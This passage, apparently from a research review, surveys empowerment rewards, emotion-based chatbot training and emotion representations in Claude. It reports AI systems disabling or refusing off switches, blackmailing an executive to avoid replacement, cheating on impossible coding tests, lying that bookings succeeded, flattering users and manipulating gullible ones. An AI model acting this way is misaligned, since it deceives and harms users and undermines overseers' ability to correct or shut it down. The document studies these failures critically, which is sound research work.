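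The claim must be true of an agent that is actually rewarded for empowerment. The robot with the off switch had no task, so its reason to disable the switch could not have been that doing so would help it complete one.

Hayashi and Takahashi also make a much broader claim, about AIXI. This is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable world and plans perfectly in all of them. No computer could run it. A newer version, Self-AIXI, learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every plan. In the form that Hayashi and Takahashi use, its objective includes a penalty for the gap between its prediction of itself and the best policy. They rearrange the equations to give, in outline,

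variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment even if nobody designed it to.

The equation does not show that ideal agents seek power. Variational empowerment underestimates the true value, and closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without giving the agent more options. If the best policy for some task is to sit on a charging dock forever, the agent will learn to predict itself perfectly and the gap will vanish, but the agent will have no more control than before. Proving that ideal agents seek power would require showing that their best policies lead to states with many options, which brings back the older question of whether options are useful for the task.

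Hayashi and Takahashi also treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same drive. Salge and colleagues distinguish the two because an agent with high empowerment may leave the rest of its world unexplored.

According to the paper, which is theoretical and presents no experiments, a designer can tune the empowerment term or reduce it over time so that the task reward eventually dominates. In that case the agent ends up performing as well as AIXI, and the separate drive for power fades. But the effects of that drive may remain. If the robot disables its off switch early in training, while empowerment still has a large weight, the switch stays disabled after the weight falls to zero. A designer who relies on fading would have to reset the world afterwards or keep the agent away from irreversible actions until the weight is small.

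### Rewarding the user's empowerment

If an agent with more options can be dangerous, a designer might instead reward it for giving people more options. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with principles that included keeping human empowerment high. Yuqing Du's group in 2020 and Vivek Myers's in 2024 trained assistants on approximations of human empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. If the person can reach more states, the one they want is more likely to be among them.

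The dial problem returns in a new form. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can offer a person one of two things for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, worth 9 bits. The second is real help with whichever of four goals the person has. The person can reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possibilities, worth 3.70 bits. An assistant rewarded for the person's empowerment provides the switches and leaves all four goals out of reach. Adding switches or steps can make its preference for the switches arbitrarily strong.

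The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was something the person might want. They ranked the states by the person's empowerment and by how well the person could achieve their possible goals. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. So empowerment is only a rough guide to useful power even in favourable conditions, and in unfavourable ones an assistant can raise it by providing toys.

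Measuring only information also ignores which action produces which result. If somebody rewires a remote control so that each button does what a different button used to do, the buttons carry as much information as before. The assistant would get the same reward whether the person learned the new layout and lost nothing, or kept using the old labels and got the wrong result every time.

### Bystanders

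An assistant that increases one person's empowerment may reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it, with no term in its reward for the bystander.

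The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one acting at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

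In the layouts with the worst effects, Yang and colleagues saw assistants harm the bystander in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner, since freeing them would not have helped the user.

The definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment as harm, however small, so an assistant whose effects on bystanders were random might harm them in about half the layouts. The figures for the empowerment reward are close to that or below it. They show that an assistant with this reward often harms bystanders, but not that the reward makes harm more likely than benefit. The 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence, but it is for the assistant that inferred goals. That assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander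 moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated those movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may be why the empowerment assistant had less reason to stop the bystander.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Weighting the two people equally was an arbitrary choice. An assistant in a crowded building would also have to know what every person there was able to do.

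### A robot that manages human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to design a reward that avoids both useless options and favouritism. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out a first version, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised one from a list of principles. In the revised version, the robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal it estimates C, the discounted probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

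I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …)

Squaring makes reliable options count for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The useless switches would count only if the list of goals included a particular position for them.

The robot then combines the power of everyone affected:

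P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The constant ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, the formula scores three ways of dividing four bits between two people as follows.

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.09 |

If both people start with one bit of power, nothing the robot gives to one can make up for taking the other's last bit. This protection weakens as more people are involved. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two other people can outweigh one person's last bit, and ruling this out for 1,000 others would require a ξ of about 10. The full formula also discourages the robot from trading people's power at one time against their power at another. The robot favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham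 expect the measure to miss some aspects of power that full maximisation might damage.

They derive several attractive behaviours from small models. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas their robot stops adding options when more would lead the person to make too many mistakes. If the person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and delay does them little harm, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. In the 2025 version's only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the reward can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment could not test how the robot divides power between people because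 it included only one person.

### When the robot refuses to be paused

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their robot would do about its own off switches. In their model, a person has more power while the robot is working than while it isn't. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button because being destroyed would end its help for good. It usually leaves the pause button enabled, but disables it if it predicts that the person will use the buttons too often or estimates that its help makes too large a difference.

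A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a working button gives the person one extra bit per step, because they can choose whether the robot runs, and the robot's help adds d bits per step. A pause removes those d bits for one step, so enabling the button raises the person's expected power only if the robot predicts pauses on fewer than 1/d of the steps. Destroying the robot removes d bits at every later step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is nine times stricter.

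| Value of the robot's help (bits a step) | Robot allows pausing if it expects it on fewer than | Robot allows destruction if the chance per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of steps | 5.6% |
| 5 | 20% of steps | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10% of steps | 1.1% |

This robot resists being switched off because people would lose a helper, whereas the robot that maximised its own empowerment resisted because it would lose its own options. The more useful this robot estimates it is, the more it resists, so if it overestimates how much it helps, it will resist when it shouldn't.

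Heitzig and Potham's conclusion lists "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the robot's likely behaviours. They add that it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. But the robot calculates that power from its own model of the world, and people are most likely to want to stop a robot when they think its model is wrong, so the robot would be using the disputed model to decide whether to let them. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking", and they ask for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

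They also predict that, as a side effect, a robot that shares its research findings may end up with more power than the people it serves, because only the robot understands some of the results. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs help them cooperate. These predictions come from reasoning about the reward, and no experiment has tested them or the behaviour with the buttons.

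Changing whose power the agent maximises therefore removes its direct reward for gaining power, but not every reason to keep the power it has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. They also report that a robot rewarded for people's ability to achieve their goals can exploit the choice of which goals to count. A designer could avoid the pause-button problem by keeping the button outside the robot's control, so that the robot's estimate of its own usefulness doesn't affect whether the button works.

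## Language models rewarded for the user's emotion

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to make the person they are talking to feel better. Heitzig and Potham's robot, by contrast, tries to increase people's power regardless of how they feel about it. McDuff and Kapoor's car was also rewarded for a human reaction, but the reaction was predicted and the car had no passenger to influence, whereas a chatbot can change its user's feelings and beliefs.

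Suppose a user has quarrelled with their sister over a loan the user forgot to repay. The chatbot could help plan the repayment and an apology. It could also flatter the user by calling the sister petty, or persuade the user that the relationship was never worth much. If the user's mood ends at 90 out of 100 each time, all three responses earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever raises the score most reliably.

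### A simulated user with a mood score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with simulated users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user from a script with a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the reply fits the hidden intention and how the character would feel about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100 by at most 10 points and writes the user's next message to match. The user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and ends the conversation if it falls very low.

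The reward for the whole conversation is

r = final emotion score ÷ 100

The score measures how much the user enjoys and engages with the conversation, but not whether the user's problem improves.

Rewarding only the final score gives the model no reason to prolong a conversation. Suppose a user starts at 60, the model can add 10 points a turn, and a conversation lasts at most eight turns. The model gets the highest reward by bringing the user to 100 and letting the conversation end. If the reward were the sum of the scores from every turn, that plan would earn 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.4, while holding the user at 90 through the eighth turn would earn 6.9.

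The 500 training users are split roughly evenly among eight hidden intentions. Some users want advice, others want a listener or help reflecting on their own behaviour, 66 want to hear that they are not at fault, and 57 want praise.

Wang's group used two standard algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far the model can change in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) runs several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces the replies in those whose final reward is above average. The table shows the versions that wrote out reasoning before each reply.

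| | Before training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score, emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| Users who reached 100 | 2% | 42% | 34% |
| Users who ended below 10 | 76% | 9% | 10% |
| Average final score, everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, which scored 82.4 on emotional support. This version's other abilities hardly changed. Without the written reasoning, PPO reached 61.7 and GRPO 68.3.

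The model also changed how it responded to users. At first it offered structured solutions, and almost everything it tried, including empathy, lowered the user's score. After training it praised and empathised much more, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues count telling a story from the supporter's own life as one form of deep empathy, but a language model has to make that story up.

### How far to trust the simulated user

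Many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that outputs a score without an explanation. Wang and colleagues expect less reward hacking with their simulated users because researchers can read the reasoning behind the score, and because the users want such different things that no single trick should please them all. They also checked that the model had not just learned to write longer replies.

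Readable reasoning makes reward hacking easier to notice, but the score is still a language model's estimate of how an invented person feels, and there is no correct answer to check it against, as there is for a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the main test, so a model that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's tendencies would have scored well.

Wang's group tried a stricter simulated user, which revealed less and rewarded only replies that met its goal. The ordinary users responded well to 52.4 per cent of a set of supportive replies, and the strict ones to 33.1 per cent. With strict users, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Some of that fall must reflect a harder test, but Wang's group acknowledges that the ordinary users may respond well to general encouragement that misses their goal.

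Training on the strict users did not help. The model scored only 44.7 with strict users and 66.4 with ordinary ones, probably because a weak model that almost never pleases anyone gets little reward to learn from. Users who are easy to please are therefore more useful early in training, but they are also easier to game. *RLVER* is not the only work that simulates such users. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) observes that simulated help-seekers often explain themselves clearly and accept support within a few turns, which makes the systems that talk to them look better than they are.

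In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the trained models on simulated users who manipulated them, escalated, or demanded unconditional validation. The PPO model had a final score of 0.963 out of 1, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, and none of its conversations collapsed. But it did no better than the untrained model on a separate measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit this finding to simulated users of this kind.

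### Echo-N1 and other successors

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model with two rewards:

r = empathy + human-likeness

The empathy and human-likeness rewards are each either 0 or 1. The empathy reward is 1 if a specially trained judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and rated 3 out of 5. Once the model's reply beats the reference, adding more warmth doesn't increase the reward. The human-likeness reward is 1 if a second judge thinks a person wrote the reply.

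The team used general-purpose language models to judge human-likeness. The reward kept rising as the companion's text grew stranger, because the judge still rated it as human-like. The researchers then trained their own judge and kept the strange replies as difficult test cases. They also found that a judge trained without the preceding conversation rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. These are clear cases of reward hacking, and they occurred with judges that reason in words, so readable reasoning offers limited protection.

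Zhang, Sun and colleagues also criticise the simulator used in *RLVER* because the same system plays the user and scores the replies. In their own test, the model that plays the user has no access to the scoring criteria.

Their empathy judge uses the conversation to infer what users need, because people often misjudge this. Someone who claims to like enthusiasm may want calm, practical help when under stress. This is plausible, but the judge could favour reassurance when a user has asked for the truth. The human-likeness reward also has a drawback, because a reply that reminds users they are talking to a machine would presumably lose it.

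Later papers from 2026 mostly changed how the model learns from the emotion score. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the model more practice with the kinds of user it satisfied about half the time. Its score on the same emotional-support test rose from 53.87 to 79.24, about 7 points more than with practice spread evenly across kinds of user. They kept the simulated user fixed because a user that learned alongside the model might become too accepting.

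*MICA* (2026) describes the user's unmet needs as a point in space and rewards each reply for bringing that point closer to zero. Like Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive, this reward also penalizes moves further away, so a model cannot gain reward overall by upsetting the user and then soothing them. *EIBench* (2026) similarly adds a reward for each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage.

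### Lowering the bar for everyone

The variety of users was meant to prevent reward hacking. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They retrained the same small model in the *RLVER* environment and varied only the share of users who privately want validation, using 0, 12, 24.6 (the original mix) and 50 per cent.

They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had found half of these writers at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the writers at fault that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34 to 36 per cent. Each 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix raised it by 3 to 4 points, so the original mix would raise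 it by roughly 8 to 11.

Across the six models trained with the two largest shares, the rise was only slightly smaller for writers at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong (11.1 points) than for those who made no request (12.7 points).

Averaging over users explains this. As an invented example, suppose that excusing a person at fault raises a validation-seeker's score by 10 and lowers anyone else's by 2. If the model cannot tell which users seek validation, and 24.6 per cent do, excusing everyone changes the average score by 0.246 × 10 − 0.754 × 2 = +0.95. If only 12 per cent do, the change is −0.56, and candour scores higher. In real conversations the gains and losses vary, so a larger share of validation-seekers means that excusing people scores higher in more cases.

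The trained models still cleared people in the right more often than people in the wrong, but they cleared both groups more often than before training. About three-quarters of the effect remained when Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that was given neither the user's hidden goal nor the score. That model could still read the user's reactions, which probably conveyed the same preference.

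Published models show a similar pattern, though they differ from their base models in more than the reward. Five of the six models the researchers could use were more likely than their base models to excuse people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The *RLVER* model trained with GRPO did so 3 to 6 points more often. The controlled experiments mostly used one small model and one family of simulated users, so the size of the effect for other models and users is unknown.

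### Finding the users who reward harm

When Zhang, Xie and colleagues let the model see the user's goal during training, it no longer became more lenient with everyone. It sided with at least 96 per cent of the users who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with users who had other goals.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found a more dangerous form of this targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users in four settings:

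- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
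- In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models of another family.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everybody else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in some other way, without mentioning gullibility.

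A model that treats all users alike will excuse everyone only if the reward it gains from validation-seekers exceeds the reward it loses with other users. If it can tell users apart, it can excuse only the validation-seekers and lose no reward with the other 98 per cent, so exploiting even a tiny minority raises its reward. Remembering users makes it easier for a chatbot to tell them apart, so personalisation may spare most people the flattery while making it worse for the few who reward it.

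Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but once lying was no longer rewarded, the booking model began to talk users out of booking.

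Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harm. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as it had before training. When the researchers asked a similar model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulated feedback was crude, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a few real users reward harmful replies, which is plausible. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer-term manipulation would emerge.

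### Approval from real users

The best-known case with real people began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials rated it well. A thumbs-up measures approval rather than emotion, but it too records a reaction in the moment. OpenAI's explanation is a retrospective account, not a controlled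 experiment, so it cannot show how much of the flattery the new reward caused.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a reward has this effect. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each reply changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time before training, and agreement always receives one more unit of reward than correction. After training, it will agree 40 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 65 per cent with β = 2. If correction received one more unit instead, agreement would fall to 8 per cent with β = 1.

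Training on people's preferences can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which replies the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to many questions that contained a mistake. For each question, 64 replies agreed with the mistake and 64 corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

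They propose a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example, the penalty would be one unit. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. It also requires a program that reliably detects agreement. Penalties that Zhang, Xie and colleagues devised for their own models worked in some runs and failed in others.

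### Feeling better now and judging later

The user who forgot the loan might feel better if told that the sister is petty, but worse a month later when she no longer calls. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The simulated users in *RLVER* don't exist after the conversation ends, so the reward can't reflect whether they would later change their minds.

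A designer working with real users could ask them for a second rating after a month. Suppose flattery gets a rating of 0.9 on the day and 0.2 a month later, while honest help gets 0.6 and then 0.8. A reward based only on the first rating is higher for flattery. If the later rating makes up 70 per cent of the reward and the first makes up the rest, the reward is 0.41 for flattery and 0.74 for honest help.

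These numbers assume that the user finds out. Someone whom the chatbot has convinced that a quarrel was their sister's fault may still be grateful a month later, so a later rating can reward the chatbot for having steered them. People who were badly hurt may also be the least likely to answer. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the simulated users gave some of their feedback after acting on the advice but before it had done them any harm. They were enjoying themselves at that point, so the model earned reward for encouraging them.

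The Reddit votes are a different kind of check because the voters have no stake in the chatbot's reply. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used them only for testing. They recommend that tests separate people who are at fault from those who are not, and include an explicit request for honesty, because the usual tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change in their models.

### When comfort is the task

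An emotion reward makes most sense when the person mainly wants comfort. A numbered list of solutions is a failed response to grief even if every item is correct, and no program can check a consoling reply against a right answer. The untrained model in *RLVER* left 76 per cent of its simulated users with a score below 10, so there was a real fault to correct, even if part of the later gain came from pleasing DeepSeek-V3 in particular.

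Comfort is also rarely all a person needs. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding and finally practical guidance. A fixed standard would misjudge replies at some of these stages. A reward based on the user's emotion at the end of the conversation lets the model change its approach along the way, provided that the simulated user's needs change as a real person's would.

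Warmth does not require flattery either. In the Reddit test, most warm replies that also named the writer's fault did not count as excusing it. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues removed the simulated users who sought validation, training on the emotion reward no longer led the Qwen model to excuse people. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a separate test of emotional intelligence, did not depend on the mix of users, so removing the validation-seekers did no visible harm there. But the trained models scored between 48 and 58 on that test, compared with 50.3 for the untrained model, so the large gains with simulated users may not carry over to other measures of empathy.

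The untrained model cleared only 61 per cent of the writers whom Reddit readers had found not at fault. Training on the original mix of users raised this to between 67 and 78 per cent. Training made the model more likely to clear writers in general, which misled people who were at fault but also correctly reassured more of those who were not.

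## Emotion representations and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In most of the cases so far, a designer put emotion into the reward, most recently by training chatbots on their users' moods. Emotion can also affect what a model does when the reward has no emotion term. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) examines the inner workings of the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and describes no reward for being calm, happy or in control. Yet the researchers could make the model cheat more often by strengthening its internal representation of desperation, and less often by strengthening its representation of calm.

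Anthropic traces these representations to how language models learn. A model first learns to predict human writing, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking emotion improves its predictions. Developers then train the model to play an assistant. Their instructions cannot cover every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human behaviour. This later training also made some emotions, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", more active in Sonnet 4.5, and others, such as "enthusiastic", less active.

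### Directions for 171 emotions

As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which a character felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the next step, which for "desperate" amounts to

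v = average activation for desperate stories − average activation for all the other stories

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) over the desperate stories and (2, 2) over the rest. The direction v would be the difference, (3, 0). Researchers steer the model toward desperation by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it works. Adding half of v would change an activation of (4, 7) to (5.5, 7). Subtracting v steers the model away from desperation.

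The directions passed several checks. Each was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion, in a large collection of documents that the researchers had not written for the purpose. Their activity depended on meaning as well as emotional words. When the researchers changed only the number in a user's message about taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. Williams adds that the main axis of variation among the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

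### Tests that no honest solution could pass

In one set of coding tasks, the model could pass the tests only by cheating. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists. For example, if the numbers in every test list were evenly spaced, a program could multiply the length of the list by the average of its first and last numbers. For the list 2, 4, 6, 8, this gives the correct sum of 20, but for 1, 9, 9, 3 it gives 8 when the sum is 22.

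Activity along the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Because this pattern alone could be a coincidence or a by-product of reading about failure, the researchers also steered the model across a set of similar tasks. Steering toward desperation increased cheating, and steering toward calm reduced it.

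The model's text did not reliably show this effect. When the researchers reduced calm, the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased desperation, cheating rose by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

Steering is better evidence here than emotional prompts, because a prompt that changes the mood often changes the instructions too. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small Qwen model impossible coding tasks and followed its first attempt with messages in different tones. After a "pressure" message, 11 of 20 replies contained signs of a shortcut, compared with none after a calm one. But the pressure message also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Signs of a shortcut appeared in none of the replies to a message that only shamed the model for failing, and in 3 of 20 replies to one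 about an urgent system failure. So permission to cheat probably mattered more than stress.

Usman also tested steering on four questions that each offered an honest option and a shortcut. Steering toward pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 52 to 59 per cent in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 16 to 12 per cent in one with 0.8 billion. With so few questions, the reversal may be noise, but the pilot does not show that the effect in Claude extends to small models.

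### Blackmail in a fictional company

The second case study used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves as this snapshot did. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

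The snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" representation was active while the model read other people's desperate emails, then spiked as it reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72 per cent and steering toward calm lowered it to zero.

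Other emotions had less obvious effects:

- Moderate anger increased blackmail. Under strong anger, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage.
- Reducing nervousness increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.
- Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, according to a passage that Williams quotes from the full paper.

The last result is hard to explain with a single valence score for emotion, because sadness and desperation are both unpleasant but changed the rate of blackmail in opposite directions.

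### Why steering is not a reward

Steering changes Claude's activations during a run but, unlike a reward used in training, leaves its weights unchanged. Claude was not rewarded for being desperate or calm in these experiments, so it could not learn to pursue either state. The results therefore cannot show whether a model would seek calm, or what it would do if a designer rewarded calm.

These results show that a model's internal state can change how likely it is to exploit a flaw in the same tests. The reward formula was enough to explain the reward hacking by the robot on its dock. In Claude's coding tasks, the tests allowed a shortcut to pass, but the "desperate" direction affected whether the model took it.

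Researchers also dispute whether these states should be called emotions. Anthropic calls them functional emotions, meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, and does not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this goes too far, because fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a whole episode, whereas the directions in Claude influence the next words much as any other feature of the context does. Anthropic's finding that the directions mostly follow the current text supports part of this objection. For instance, when Claude writes a story, the directions track the character's emotions and may afterwards return to tracking the assistant's.

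Williams objects that valence should make an agent seek more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant, and finds little evidence that these states do so. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated pleasant emotions, and steering it toward a pleasant emotion while it read an option made it favour that option more. These results could reflect a preference or a judgement about value, without any state that works like pleasure.

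A reward that does not mention emotion may still affect emotion representations. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze, with rewards for some squares and penalties for others. Paths ending in reward and paths ending in penalty produced activations in nearly opposite directions. Steering toward the penalty direction made the model backtrack, refuse more often and report less confidence in its answers. The same steering had the same effects on a copy that had never seen the maze, so Han's group concluded that training had used an existing axis. That axis aligned only weakly with emotional valence, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment.

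### The best level of dominance

Desperation and calm are only two points in the space that psychologists describe with valence, arousal and dominance. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, an open model, along all three axes and measured how well it did its tasks. To find the features for each axis, they gave the model the same task with contrasting emotion labels and looked for internal features that changed consistently. They then set each axis to levels between −10 and 10, where 0 is neutral.

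Task success peaked at a moderate level on all three axes. For dominance, the best level depended on task difficulty. On easier tasks the model did best at −6, where it checked its work repeatedly. On harder quantitative and scientific problems it did best at +3, and the researchers suggest that too much deliberation introduced errors on these problems.

They also built an agent that used the model to plan, make decisions and carry out tasks in several steps.

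| Axis | Best level for the agent | Gain in success rate over neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% |

These gains are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 57.5 to 60.7 per cent in one reasoning test counts as a gain of 5.6 per cent. The researchers also compared the best of several levels with neutral, which would produce some gain by chance alone. But when they steered random features instead, performance varied about 70 per cent less, so the chosen features mattered. The overall trends were similar in a second model, gpt-oss-20B.

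The curves suggest that a reward that always rises with dominance would favour pushing the model past its best level on hard problems and in the wrong direction on easy ones. This is an inference, since Sun, Li and colleagues did not train on such a reward. Their dominance axis also represents something like confidence, and they measured task performance and safety, not whether the agent tried to gain power.

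Other effects of steering are steady, with no peak in the middle. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues varied valence and arousal in three models but did not test dominance. Raising arousal made the models steadily more compliant, refusing less and agreeing more with users' opinions. On one set of political questions, Llama 3.1-8B agreed with the user 61 per cent of the time with arousal lowered, 78 per cent without steering and 84 per cent with arousal raised.

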